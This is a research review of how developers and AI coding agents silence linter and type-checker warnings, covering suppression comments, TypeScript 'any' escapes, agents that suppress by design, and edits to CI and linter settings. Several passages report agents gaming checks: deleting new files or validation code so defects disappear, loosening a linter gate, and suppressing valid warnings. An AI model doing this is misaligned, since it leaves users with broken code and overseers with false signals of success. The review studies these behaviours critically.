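Surveys can reveal motives that leave no trace in the code, though most of them ask about analyzers in general. Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, surveyed 375 developers at Microsoft, 46% of whom said they suppressed warnings. Respondents ranked unwanted checks that are on by default as the worst thing about using analyzers, followed by bad warning messages and then false positives. By contrast, Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers on security analyzers and found that over two-thirds mentioned false positives as a problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output. Counting papers measures what researchers write about, and they often cite one another, so the Microsoft ranking is better evidence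 of what bothers developers.

There is good evidence that warnings are often unclear. Wadhams (2024), in *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing*, describes a test of 46 analyzers by Nachtigall and colleagues. Over half gave too little detail in their messages, and over three-quarters offered poor suggestions for fixing the code. *What the Fix?* (2024) covers more than 100 rules from 16 analyzers and finds that the documentation explains why a rule matters for only half of them. When Yang and colleagues collected 200 popular questions about Python linters from Stack Overflow and Reddit, 37% were about what the rules check and how linters differ.

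The only direct counts of how often confusion leads to a suppression are the 6% and 8% in the table, and they are probably too low. Christakis and Bird suggest that users who know little about how an analyzer works may dismiss any slightly confusing warning as false. If so, some developers who report a false positive have misunderstood a correct warning without realizing it, so they can't report confusion as the reason.

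The evidence on team rules is more direct. In Hu and colleagues' study, 73 of 206 Python warnings (35%) conflicted with conventions that the developers preferred, more than the 63 that were false positives. One developer named a function `getvalue()` to match a library, although Pylint's rules required a different style. Team policy also influences which warnings developers look at. In *Context Is King*, Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues asked 25 developers how they choose. The most common answer was the severity of the warning. Team policy came second, with about a quarter to a third of the answers, depending on whether the developers were writing code, reviewing it or running automated builds.

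Deadlines are the most familiar explanation but have the least evidence. *Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI* (2025) lists time constraints among the reasons developers suppress warnings, but it cites earlier research for this and gives no figure. In the survey by Vassallo and colleagues, one respondent mentioned the effort of fixing a warning as a factor, and the researchers add that developers might postpone minor issues as a deadline approaches. Deadlines probably have some effect, but nobody seems to have compared suppressions written just before a release with those written at quieter times, although version histories contain the dates.

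### How often an alarm on every suppression would be wrong

Suppose a team sets up an alarm that treats every suppression as a sign of a hidden problem. The alarm is right as often as suppressions hide real problems. In the two Java samples, 101 of 368 and 116 of 340 suppressions were technical debt:

(101 + 116) / (368 + 340) = 217 / 708 ≈ 31%

About 31 of every 100 alarms would be right. The share would be lower in the Python data, where postponed and misunderstood warnings together make up 39 of 206, or 19%. Even if all 22 unexplained suppressions also hid real problems, it would rise only to 30%.

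Few developers would tolerate so many false alarms. Christakis and Bird asked developers for the highest false-positive rate they would accept in an analyzer, and only 24% accepted a rate as high as 20%. A team that ignores its linter because of false positives would probably ignore this alarm even sooner.

The alarm might work better on new suppressions than on old ones. Liargkovas and colleagues downloaded only the latest version of each repository, so their sample leaves out suppressions that developers had already removed after fixing the problem. Developers have no such reason to remove suppressions of false positives unless the tool improves. Real problems may therefore be more common among new suppressions than among those that remain years later, but neither study measures the difference.

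The alarm would also be more accurate if it ignored some files. Of the 340 annotations, 94 were in test code or outside the proper scope of the analysis, for instance in generated files. If the alarm could skip these without missing any of the technical debt, it would be right in 116 of 246 cases, or 47%. Improving on that would require some understanding of the code.

Checking suppressions can be worthwhile even when most of them hide false alarms. If 31% hide a real problem, a reviewer has to check a little over three suppressions, on average, to find one. If each check takes two minutes, that is between six and seven minutes per problem. Of the 116 problems behind the Java annotations, 96 were easy to fix. The effort would be easier to justify for rules that catch crashes than for rules about naming and layout.

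## What agents do when a type checker or linter complains

Code can avoid warnings without a suppression comment. Languages with type checkers usually offer type escapes, constructs that make the checker stop checking a value. These are ordinary code, so a reviewer or tool that looks only for suppression comments will miss them. The most direct comparison of how coding agents and people treat a type checker is a count of type escapes in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types.

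### Three type escapes in TypeScript

Suppose an online shop calculates discounts like this:

```typescript
interface Order {
  total: number;
  coupon?: { percent: number };
}

function discount(order: Order): number {
  return order.total * order.coupon.percent / 100;
}
```

The question mark means that an order may have no coupon. Under strict settings, TypeScript therefore reports an error in the last line of the function, because `order.coupon` may be undefined. A proper fix is to write `(order.coupon?.percent ?? 0)`, which gives orders without a coupon a discount of zero. Each of these three versions also removes the error:

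```typescript
// 1. "any"
function discount(order: any): number {
  return order.total * order.coupon.percent / 100;
}

// 2. Type assertion
function discount(order: Order): number {
  const coupon = order.coupon as { percent: number };
  return order.total * coupon.percent / 100;
}

// 3. Non-null assertion
function discount(order: Order): number {
  return order.total * order.coupon!.percent / 100;
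}
```

All three crash when a customer has no coupon, because TypeScript discards its types before the program runs and adds no check at run time. They differ in how much type checking they turn off. The exclamation mark tells the checker only that this one value exists. The type assertion replaces the checker's type for one value with a type the programmer chose. With `any`, the checker accepts whatever the function does with the order, including a misspelling such as `order.totl`, and it lets other code call `discount("hello")`. Values taken from an `any` value are usually `any` as well, so code that nobody edited can also lose type checking.

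A type escape, like a suppression, can be justified. If the calling code has already confirmed that the order has a coupon, the exclamation mark is correct. An escape weakens an existing check when it replaces a type, such as when `order: Order` becomes `order: any`. Using `any` in a new function leaves the new code less protected but doesn't weaken an existing check.

### How often agents add "any"

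*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared pull requests by agents and humans. The researchers used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They used text patterns and then a language model to select pull requests that concerned TypeScript types, such as those that fixed type errors or added annotations. This left 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by humans.

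The agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and the humans 0.24 times. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents are nine times "more likely" to introduce `any`, but a ratio of averages doesn't measure likelihood. They report a standardized difference (Cohen's *d*) of 0.32, which is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of the counts. The spread is therefore about (2.16 − 0.24) / 0.32 = 6, nearly three times the agents' average. Since a count can't fall below zero, much of that average must come from a minority of pull requests that added many at once. The human average is fragile too, because it represents only about 65 uses of `any`, and one more human pull request with 65 would have doubled it.

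The bigger problem is that the counts are per pull request, and Lee and colleagues describe no adjustment for how much code each one changed. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that pull requests by agents and humans differ in how much code they change and how the changes are spread out. If the agents' pull requests in this sample contained three times as much TypeScript as the humans', their rate of `any` per line would be three times the human rate instead of nine, and if they contained nine times as much, the rates would be equal.

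Another result in the paper makes it plausible that the agents' pull requests were larger. The agents used 5.5 to 6.7 different advanced type features per pull request, depending on the agent, while humans used 2.66. The agents used every construct more often, including the safe ones, as one would expect if they wrote more TypeScript each time, though they may also have a more elaborate style. Size seems unlikely to explain the whole ninefold gap, but these data don't show how much of it size explains.

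Comparing additions with removals partly corrects for the size of a change, because a larger change offers more chances for both. Cursor added `any` 2.46 times for each time it removed it, and Codex 2.34 times. Copilot removed it more often than it added it, so a finding about agents in general may not hold for the one a team uses. The difference may also come from the work people gave them, since an agent asked to clean up types will remove `any` and one asked to convert old JavaScript quickly will add it.

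Lee and colleagues also conclude that agents "prioritize compilation success" over sound types, but their data contain only the finished changes. It would take logs of the agents' sessions to tell whether an agent wrote `any` from the start or only after the compiler rejected its code.

### Whether reviewers accept it more readily

The same paper reports a surprising result about acceptance. Maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of the humans', which Lee and colleagues describe as an acceptance rate 1.8 times higher. But maintainers also rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the humans'. The rest had no decision, and that group makes up about 12% of the agents' pull requests and 72% of the humans'. Among those with a decision, the ranking reverses:

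Agents: 45.8 / (45.8 + 42.6) ≈ 52% accepted

Humans: 25.3 / (25.3 + 2.6) ≈ 91% accepted

The human figure is based on only about 75 decisions, and the 194 undecided pull requests might be accepted less often. But if maintainers accepted just over a third of those, the human acceptance rate would match the agents' 52%. The claim that maintainers prefer the agents' TypeScript therefore has little support.

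The paper doesn't compare pull requests that add `any` with those that don't, so neither calculation shows how reviewers react to it. The differences between agents don't show this either. Codex had the highest acceptance rate, 60.3%, and Copilot, which removed more `any` than it added, had the lowest, 33.0%, but with five agents doing different kinds of work, that could easily be a coincidence.

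### Two annotation tools on the same code

Python's equivalent of `any` is `Any`. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026) avoids the problem of unequal changes by comparing two annotation tools on the same code. The researchers removed all the type annotations from 12 Python projects, leaving 12,984 function parameters and return values for each tool to annotate. Aider, a general-purpose coding assistant, asks a language model about each function. Salt, the researchers' own tool, first works out as many types as it can from how the functions call each other, then asks the model about the rest and gives it the evidence.

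Across three models, Aider wrote 82.3% more annotations consisting only of `Any` than Salt did. Of Aider's, 66.7% differed from what the projects' developers had written, compared with 49.0% of Salt's. So for every 100 that Salt wrote, 49 of which didn't match the developers' types, Aider wrote about 182, of which about 122 didn't match. Almost all of Aider's extra `Any` annotations were in places where the developers had written something else. Oh and colleagues don't give the absolute numbers, so these annotations could make up a large or small share of the 12,984 places.

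The two tools used the same models on the same code, so the difference must come from how the tools work. Salt's advantage suggests that some uses of `Any` result from missing information. A model that isn't given information about what a function receives may use `Any` because it is always allowed. A team could reduce these uses by giving the agent better information about the code, without banning `Any`.

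The experiment also shows that a type checker's error count can be a poor measure of annotation quality. Oh and colleagues ran the type checker Pyrefly on the results. With the model GLM-4.7, Aider's annotations caused 997 new errors and Salt's caused 1,012. With gpt-oss, the counts were 925 and 911. The tools look almost equal by this measure, but `Any` can prevent errors from appearing, so a tool that uses it more often can get a lower count without writing better annotations.

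This compares two tools with each other, not with humans. Both tools were filling in blanks rather than responding to error messages.

### Agents designed to suppress

Some agents suppress warnings by design. *CodeCureAgent* first decides whether a warning from the Java analyzer SonarQube is worth fixing, then either repairs the code or suppresses the warning. It considers whether the analyzer applied the rule correctly, whether the developer might have violated the rule on purpose, and whether a fix would break something. Its "false positives" therefore include some correct warnings that it judges not worth fixing.

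In one case, SonarQube warned that a call to `compareNewerIsLower` passed two versions in the wrong order. The agent read the rule's documentation and looked up where the project used the methods. It found that the swap was deliberate because the surrounding method returns the opposite comparison. The agent then added the comment `//NOSONAR Intentional param inversion`, which gives reviewers the reason. Like a bare `# noqa`, `NOSONAR` hides every warning on its line, but the designers preferred it to an annotation that covers a whole method or class.

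The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, in a version from April 2025, on 1,000 warnings from 106 projects. It classified 304 as false positives. One of the researchers checked 291 verdicts by hand, one for each rule:

| The agent's verdict | Checked | Wrong | What a wrong verdict leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem, so fix it | 191 | 5 (3%) | An unneeded edit, which may break the code |
| False positive, so suppress it | 100 | 19 (19%) | A comment that hides a valid warning |

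Nearly one in five suppressions silenced a warning that deserved a fix. The agent wrongly silenced 19 of the 205 valid warnings in the sample, or about 9%. These rates may not hold in an ordinary project, where a few common rules produce most of the warnings. In about half of the 24 wrong verdicts, the model contradicted information it already had. In most of the others, the rule's documentation was vague or imprecise.

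The system's safeguards can't catch this kind of mistake. Before accepting a change, *CodeCureAgent* builds the project, confirms that the warning is gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests. A suppression comment will almost always pass these checks because it changes nothing except the warning, and 303 of the 304 suppressions did. Those 303 are counted among the 968 "plausible fixes" that make up the system's headline success rate of 96.8%. It would make sense for a team with limited time to review the suppressions first, since they were about a third of the verdicts checked but contained 19 of the 24 errors.

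*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system that adds types to old JavaScript so that TypeScript can check it. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through two private repositories with 81,000 lines of code and resolved all 633 initial type errors in about 20 minutes, for $25. The paper counts suppressed errors as resolved, and the agents often suppressed errors instead of fixing them. They wrote 409 suppression comments. Pohle considers 383 of these necessary and says the agents could have avoided the other 26 by tracing an error to its source. The 409 comments don't translate directly into a share of the 633 errors, since one comment can cover several errors and new annotations can reveal more.

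This was reasonable because the system forbade changes to how the program behaves, and after each edit it compared the resulting JavaScript with the original. An agent that found a real bug therefore had to suppress the error and mark it for human review instead of fixing it. Harmless code that TypeScript couldn't accept got a neutral explanation. The agent suppressed errors with the comment `@ts-expect-error`, and TypeScript reports an error if that comment no longer has anything to suppress. This prevents the buildup of useless comments that Hu and colleagues found in Python projects.

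These suppressions are declared. Like the comments that `--add-noqa` writes when a team first adopts a linter, they don't weaken any existing check. They work as intended only if people read the notes. Pohle doesn't report how many comments marked real bugs, whether the explanations were correct, or whether anyone later fixed the bugs.

### Why counts of visible warnings miss silenced ones

Several larger studies run an analyzer on repositories and count what it reports. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) examined repositories before and after their first agent pull request and compared them with similar repositories that had not adopted agents. SonarQube warnings rose by about 18% after adoption in projects with no sign of earlier AI tools. In projects that had already used AI-assisted editors, the estimated rise was 19%, but that group was smaller and the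 result was not statistically significant.

The study counts only the warnings that SonarQube displays, so the change in the total, including suppressed warnings, could be larger or smaller than the 18% rise it found. If suppressions hid 5% of warnings before agents arrived and 10% afterward, the total rose by about 25% (1.18 × 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.25). If the hidden share fell from 10% to 5%, the total rose by about 12%. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure this share. Their result is decent evidence that visible warnings increased, but it doesn't show whether agents hide more or fewer warnings than people do, either by suppressing them or by switching off rules in the settings.

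The gap matters more in a study that credits agents with fixing problems. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits marked with an AI tool's name in 6,299 GitHub repositories. The researchers ran ESLint, Pylint and the security analyzer Semgrep on the changed files before and after each commit, and counted a warning as "fixed" if it disappeared. Pylint and ESLint obey suppression comments by default, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers turned that off. If they didn't, they would have counted a warning as fixed when a commit only silenced it with `# pylint: disable`.

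Liu and colleagues found that AI commits introduced 432,748 code smells (signs of code that is hard to maintain) and fixed 439,817. The net improvement of 7,069, one of the main results, would disappear if only 1.6% of those fixes were really suppressions. Suppressions can also make new code look better. Broad exception handling was the most common issue the AI commits introduced, with 41,374 cases, and it is also the type of warning that Python developers suppress most often. That total would not include any new broad handler added with a suppression comment.

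Suppressed warnings could also affect the study's survival figures. Liu and colleagues looked for each introduced issue in the newest version of the code and found that 22.7% remained. An issue would count as gone if someone had since suppressed its warning or deleted the file containing it.

Rerunning the analyzers with suppressions ignored would close part of this gap. It would still miss type escapes, which need a separate count because once a value is `any`, there is no suppressed error for the type checker to report.

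### What agents did to make warnings disappear

Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, come closest to directly counting agents' suppression comments. They took 870 commits meant to reorganize code without changing what it does, all from agent pull requests in AIDev. From the commits that removed the most warnings, they chose 100 cases, 70 involving Pylint and 30 involving the security analyzer Bandit, and examined how each warning had disappeared.

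Of the 140 edits the researchers recorded, one added a suppression comment, which silenced Pylint's warning about broad exceptions. By far the most common edit, with 42 cases, was removing code, which the researchers treat as ambiguous because it may have been sensible cleanup or a way to get rid of the warning. Another ten edits moved a method elsewhere, which can move the warning along with it. Bandit warns about `assert` statements because Python can skip them when it runs in optimized mode. Agents replaced the assertion with a permanent check four times and deleted it 16 times. If the assertion was guarding against bad input, deleting it cleared the warning but made the program less safe.

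One suppression in 140 edits isn't an estimate of how often agents suppress warnings, because the researchers chose the edits with the largest reductions in warnings. A comment on a single line usually removes only one warning, so ordinary suppressions had little chance of entering the sample. A comment that silences a whole file could remove dozens, so it is mildly reassuring that such comments did not dominate. Many of the agents may also have had no reason to suppress anything. Of the 239 merged pull requests with usable Pylint results, 129 (54%) introduced at least one new Pylint warning, so in many of these projects a Pylint warning evidently did not block the merge.

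None of these studies gives a rate of suppression comments per agent commit or per 1,000 lines to compare with the 1.1 per 1,000 lines that Hu and colleagues found in Python projects. Such a rate could be calculated from the agents' changes in AIDev, which is public, and suppression comments are easier to search for than `any`.

A controlled experiment gives a better view of how agents respond to a complaint, though it doesn't count suppressions. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted defects that broke project rules in 25 pull requests and gave them to Claude Code, running one of three models. In one condition, the agent received reports from a commercial checker with the location of each problem and the goal of the repair. It could not edit the rule files, so it could not weaken the checker that way. Each model had 125 runs:

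| Model | Deleted or emptied a new file, working without reports | With reports | With reports and a warning about deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

In 14% to 23% of runs with reports alone, the defect was gone, but so was a file that the pull request had added or, in a few cases, a renaming that was its purpose. These runs weakened no checks and added no suppression comments, but they lost the feature. A warning count would record them as successes. When the checker also reported deleted files, agents mostly kept the files and rewrote the code, though some removed the offending behavior from inside the file. In two Python pull requests, for example, agents satisfied a rule about which modules may depend on each other by deleting the code that validated the data.

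Wynter works for the company that sells the checker, so the checker's reported performance warrants caution. The finding about deletions is easier to believe because it does less to promote any product. But the agents had no compiler and could not run tests, so they may have deleted code more readily than they would in a normal setup.

### Which models the evidence describes

Most of these results concern models that teams have since replaced:

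| Study | Agents or models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *CodeCureAgent* | GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 version |
| Pohle | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |
| Lee and colleagues | Five agents, model versions not given | Dataset as of October 2025 |
| Almukhtar and colleagues | The same five agents | Same dataset, published in 2026 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Ten agents | Pull requests up to November 2025; most projects adopted agents in spring and summer 2025 |
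| Liu and colleagues | Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, all versions together | Repositories found through activity from January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Oh and colleagues | Gemma 4, gpt-oss and GLM-4.7 | 2026 |
| Wynter | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | November 2026 |

The models behind products such as Cursor and Claude Code change every few months, so the ninefold difference in `any` describes agents of 2025 and may be out of date. It is unclear whether newer models take fewer shortcuts. When Oh and colleagues repeated part of their test with the stronger GPT-5.5, Aider's accuracy rose to 92.7%, close to Salt's 93.1%. This suggests that better models need `Any` less often as a substitute for missing information, though the researchers did not report how often Aider used it. In Wynter's experiment, however, the largest model deleted the most when it worked without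 reports, and the smallest and oldest deleted the least.

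## Edits to linter and build settings

The agents in Wynter's experiment could not edit the rule files. In an ordinary repository, agents usually can, and changing one line in a rule file can silence more warnings than dozens of suppression comments. Researchers have counted how often people and agents edit such files, but the counts don't separate edits that tighten a check from edits that loosen it.

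### How far one edit reaches

Suppose an online shop uses the JavaScript linter ESLint with these settings:

```javascript
export default [
  { ignores: ["vendor/"] },
  {
    rules: {
      "eqeqeq": "error",
      "no-undef": "error",
      "complexity": ["error", 10]
    }
  }
];
```

`eqeqeq` requires `===`, which compares two values without converting them first. With `==`, JavaScript considers 0 equal to an empty string, so a form that tests `quantity == ""` would treat a customer's zero as a blank field. `no-undef` reports variables that nobody declared, and `complexity` limits the number of paths through a function, here to ten. *The Adoption of JavaScript Linters in Practice* (Tómasdóttir, Aniche and van Deursen, 2020) describes the three severities a rule can have. "Error" prints the warning and makes ESLint exit with status 1, which can break the build. "Warn" only prints it, and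 "off" disables the rule.

Today a developer has one `eqeqeq` warning in the folder `admin/`. Over the next six months, new code will trigger 60 more warnings: 20 from `eqeqeq`, 10 from `no-undef` and 30 from `complexity`. Twenty-five of the 60 will be in `admin/`. The table shows how many of the 60 each edit would suppress.

| Edit | No longer printed | No longer blocking a merge |
|---|---|---|
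| Suppress `eqeqeq` on today's line | 0 | 0 |
| Set `eqeqeq` to "warn" | 0 | 20 |
| Set `eqeqeq` to "off" | 20 | 20 |
| Raise the `complexity` limit to 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Add `admin/` to the ignored paths | 25 | 25 |
| Let the build continue when ESLint fails | 0 | 60 |

The figure for `complexity` assumes that 24 of the 30 functions have between 11 and 20 paths. Editing that setting would not clear today's warning, but all the other edits would let the change pass. The suppression comment has no later effect unless someone rewrites the line.

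The number of hidden warnings is only a rough guide to the harm. Raising the complexity limit hides 24 warnings about functions that are hard to follow. Ignoring `admin/` hides about as many, but some of those are about undeclared variables, which can crash a page.

A merge gate can have its own thresholds. *Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration* (2026) describes an organization whose gate rejects a change that introduces more than one "blocker" problem or more than two "critical" ones. Raising either threshold would let more problems through without changing any rules.

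### How often people change linter settings

The largest study of linter settings is *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis*, by Beller, Bholanath and colleagues (2016). They collected 168,214 settings files, mostly from GitHub, for nine analyzers of Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby code, and traced each file's changes. A little over 80% of the files had never changed. Fewer than 10% had changed once and fewer than 5% twice, though one file had changed 248 times.

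These figures probably understate how often active teams edit their settings. Nearly two-thirds of the files belong to one JavaScript linter, JSHint, and the researchers describe no filter for project size or activity, so many of the files may come from small or abandoned projects. They also chose analyzers that keep their settings in a separate file, so they would have missed cases where a team loosened a check by changing the command that runs it.

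A third of developers' changes to a file came within a week of its creation and were probably part of setting up the tool. But the median change came after 32 days, so about half came when the team had already been using the analyzer for a month or more.

Beller and colleagues measured the size of a change as lines added minus lines deleted. That says little about its effect on the check, as some edits to the shop's file show:

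| Edit | Net lines | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Change `eqeqeq` from "error" to "off" | 0 | Looser |
| Change `eqeqeq` from "warn" to "error" | 0 | Stricter |
| Add a line that ignores `admin/` | +1 | Looser |
| Add a line that turns on another rule | +1 | Stricter |
| Delete the line for `no-undef` | −1 | Looser |

More than a quarter of the changes had a net size of zero. These would include switching a rule off in place, which is the most direct way to weaken a check, as well as harmless edits such as spelling corrections. The average of 0.5 changes per file implies roughly 84,000 changes in all, and it is unknown whether they made the checks stricter or looser.

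Loosening the settings matters less where nobody enforces the check. In the same study's survey, 28 of the 36 projects that replied used an analyzer, but only 13 of those required new code to introduce no warnings. In the other 15, a developer had little need to edit the settings to get a change merged. The data are from 2014 and 2015, so enforcement may be more common now.

### Which rules people turn off

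Tómasdóttir and colleagues examined the ESLint settings of 9,548 JavaScript projects on GitHub, interviewed 15 developers and surveyed 337. About two-thirds of the projects (6,413) started from a preset, a published set of rules such as the one from Airbnb. Of these, 53% had turned off at least one rule. The most commonly disabled rule was `no-console`, which forbids printing to the console; 19% of them had turned it off. The surveyed developers disagreed about its value, with 35% considering it important and 26% unimportant.

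Counting every "off" in a settings file would greatly exaggerate how much developers loosen their linters. Tómasdóttir and colleagues found 62,287 "off" entries, but 45,024 (72%) were in projects without a preset. At the time of the study, ESLint enabled no rules by default, so turning one off in those projects had no effect. The researchers suggest that some developers list every available rule to show which ones they have considered.

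About 14% of the active rules were set to "warn" and could not break a build by themselves. Changing a rule from "off" to "warn" makes the linter stricter, and three of the interviewed developers used warnings as an adaptation period for new rules. Changing a rule from "error" to "warn" weakens the check but leaves the same line in the file. The study examined each project at only one point in time, so its data can't be used to distinguish the two changes.

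One developer said in an interview that he usually enables a set of rules, waits to see how much trouble they cause, and permanently turns off those that need too many suppression comments or too much rewriting. In the survey, 19% said they considered the effort of enforcing a rule when configuring a linter. Other developers said they turned on a rule to settle a point of style that reviewers kept arguing about. Neither the interviews nor the survey shows how often developers turn rules off compared with turning them on.

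### Whether people repair the code or the settings

A better test is what developers do right after an analyzer breaks the build. *How Open Source Projects use Static Code Analysis Tools in Continuous Integration* (Zampetti, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2017) studied 20 open-source Java projects that used the build service Travis CI. It found that developers fixed the broken builds quickly, by solving the problem rather than disabling the warning.

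This is the most reassuring evidence about people, but the conditions made a reassuring result more likely. The broken builds mostly involved coding standards. According to *Styler* (2019), the projects used seven analyzers, and the most common was Checkstyle, which focuses on style. Correcting a misplaced brace takes little more effort than switching off the rule. Analyzers that look for likely bugs broke the build less often, partly because some projects ran them in a "softer" mode that could not break it. The warnings that are hardest to fix, and so most tempting to silence, may therefore have been underrepresented.

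The study would also miss developers who ran the analyzer on their own computers and loosened its settings before submitting their code, because Travis CI would never have recorded a failure. And 20 well-run open-source projects are weak evidence about a company team close to a release deadline. The result is some evidence against the idea that people routinely disable checks to get a build through, but it doesn't provide a rate to compare with agents.

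### How often agents edit build files

The main evidence on agents concerns pipeline files, which define a repository's continuous integration jobs. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) analyzed 711,923 file changes by the five agents in the AIDev dataset. Of these, 23,161 were to files in YAML, a text format that many tools use for settings, and 7,817 of those were to pipeline files. Pipeline files therefore account for 1.1% of the agents' changes. The abstract gives this share as 3.25%, which is the share for all YAML files.

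Even the 1.1% figure may understate how often agents change pipelines, because one pull request can change hundreds of other files. About 7% of agent pull requests (2,383 of 33,580) changed a pipeline file. Ghaleb calls such changes rare, but there is no matching count for human pull requests, so it isn't clear whether agents edit pipelines more or less often than people do.

The count also leaves out most linter settings. Of the nine analyzers that Beller and colleagues studied, only RuboCop kept its settings in YAML. If an agent turned off a rule in a JSON, XML or plain-text file, that edit would not be among the 23,161 changes.

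Maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed a pipeline file and 71.80% of the others. Ghaleb suggests that the lower rate might reflect slightly closer scrutiny, but much of the gap probably comes from the mix of agents. OpenAI Codex had the highest merge rates and the lowest share of YAML changes, so it raises the average for pull requests without pipeline changes. The pattern often reverses within individual agents. Maintainers merged 59% of Copilot's pull requests with pipeline changes and 41% of its others, and for Devin the figures were 63% and 53%.

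Ghaleb then looked at 99,930 completed runs of GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. Runs succeeded 75.59% of the time for pull requests that changed GitHub Actions pipeline files and 74.87% of the time for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. For Copilot, Cursor and Devin, the success rate was significantly higher, by two to six percentage points, when they had changed the pipeline. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code.

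### Why a passing build is weak evidence

That conclusion assumes that a successful build indicates a good change. This is reasonable for changes to ordinary code, because the checks stay the same, but a pull request that edits the pipeline can change what counts as success. The build passes whether an agent fixes the code or deletes the failing job, so reviewers can't tell from the result which one it did.

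A small number of weakened checks could account for the difference Ghaleb found. The success rate for pull requests with pipeline changes was 0.72 percentage points higher than for other pull requests. If one run in a hundred passed only because the agent had removed a failing check, counting those runs as failures would lower the rate to 74.59%, slightly below the rate for other pull requests. Ghaleb suggests that agents may have written these changes more carefully, tested them more or kept them simpler. These explanations are possible, but Ghaleb did not record whether an edit loosened a check, so the data don't rule out weakened checks.

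At least one documented pull request by an agent loosened a check. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes an agent whose build settings failed with Go 1.24.1. A later revision updated the linter, reduced the set of checks it ran and let the build continue even if the linter failed. The pipeline worked again, and the revision was meant to last only until a full fix. It may have been a sensible compromise, but while it was in place, a passing build no longer showed that the code had passed the linter.

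Human developers also tolerate hidden failures. *Anticipating Future Build Results with BuildPredictor* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 12% of the builds studied contained failures that the project had chosen to ignore. Some of these are probably deliberate, such as failures in tests against an unreleased version of a programming language, but none of them are visible when the build's overall status is "passed".

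Wynter's results show that a problem can disappear much more often than it is repaired. When the largest model worked without the checker's reports, the planted defects were gone in 80% of its runs, but only 45% counted as repairs, because the deletions described earlier were excluded. Wynter could measure this difference because the scoring program was separate from both the agent and the checker, and tested for the feature as well as the defect. A study of settings edits would similarly need to examine both the check and its result.

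### A silenced error code

Even someone who reads the edit may find it hard to classify. An example comes from *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), which tests a way to make agents more reliable. At each step, a model proposes several commands, and a verifier, which can be the same model, compares them in pairs and chooses one to run.

In one task, the agent had to repair a TypeScript application so that its type check, production build and tests all passed. It had to keep TypeScript's strict mode and could not edit the test files. By step 28, two of the three groups of tests passed. The third could not run because a test file imported something from `@types/user`, and TypeScript reported error TS6137, which means that code cannot import type declaration files. The fix suggested in the error message was to import `user` instead, but that would have required editing the test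 file.

The verifier chose a command that added this to the settings of Jest, the program that ran the tests:

```javascript
diagnostics: {
  ignoreCodes: [6137],
}
```

The verifier scored this command 9 out of 10. One alternative got a 3 because it put the error code in an option meant for file paths, and another got a 2 because it created a new settings file without connecting it to Jest. Kang and colleagues call the choice of this command a "recovery". With the error silenced, all three test groups ran and all 16 tests passed, up from 13 before. A separate evaluation also passed. The agent failed this task in all three runs without the verifier and succeeded in all three with it.

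There is a strong case that the edit was a legitimate fix. The task's rules prohibited the obvious repair, strict mode stayed on, and three tests that had not been running now ran. The edit also silenced only one kind of error. If the agent had instead used the file-path option correctly, it could have exempted only the one test file, but Jest would then have ignored every type error in that file.

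But the edit also meets the definition of weakening if missing this error could matter. It applies to every file that Jest compiles with those settings, so if someone later imports a declaration file by mistake, the test run will no longer report it. The separate type check may not catch the mistake either. It had to pass while the disputed import was still in the test file, so it probably skips test files or ignores the same error. The likely harm is small, since such an import will often cause other failures. A careful developer under the same restrictions might have made the same edit. It seems fairest to call it a justified weakening that deserves a comment explaining why the error is silenced.

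The way the verifier reached its decision is more worrying. Its instructions were to reward progress toward completing the task and penalize destructive or repetitive commands, with no mention of whether a command would make a check less strict. Its written reasoning listed suppressing the error that blocked the tests as a strength of the edit, but didn't cover which future errors the setting would hide. A verifier with these instructions might score an edit that silenced a serious error just as highly. The researchers chose this one case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

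### How to tell stricter edits from looser ones

A study could classify edits by running the old and new settings on the same code. Let *W*(*s*, *c*) be the set of warnings that block a merge when settings *s* apply to code *c*. Then:

Lost = warnings in *W*(old, *c*) but not in *W*(new, *c*)

Gained = warnings in *W*(new, *c*) but not in *W*(old, *c*)

An edit is looser if it only removes warnings, stricter if it only adds them, mixed if it does both, and neutral if it does neither. If the shop turned off `complexity` and turned on a rule against unused variables, the edit would be mixed, and counting only the total number of warnings could hide the loss of the `complexity` warnings. The researchers would need a second comparison for warnings that the tool prints without blocking a merge.

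The result depends heavily on which code is used to test the settings. In a repository with a strict gate, the merged code already passes every check, so *W*(old, *c*) is empty and an edit has no warnings to remove. Even turning off the whole linter would look neutral. The researchers would have to test the settings on code that breaks the rules, such as the failing version of the pull request, code that developers wrote later, or examples with planted mistakes.

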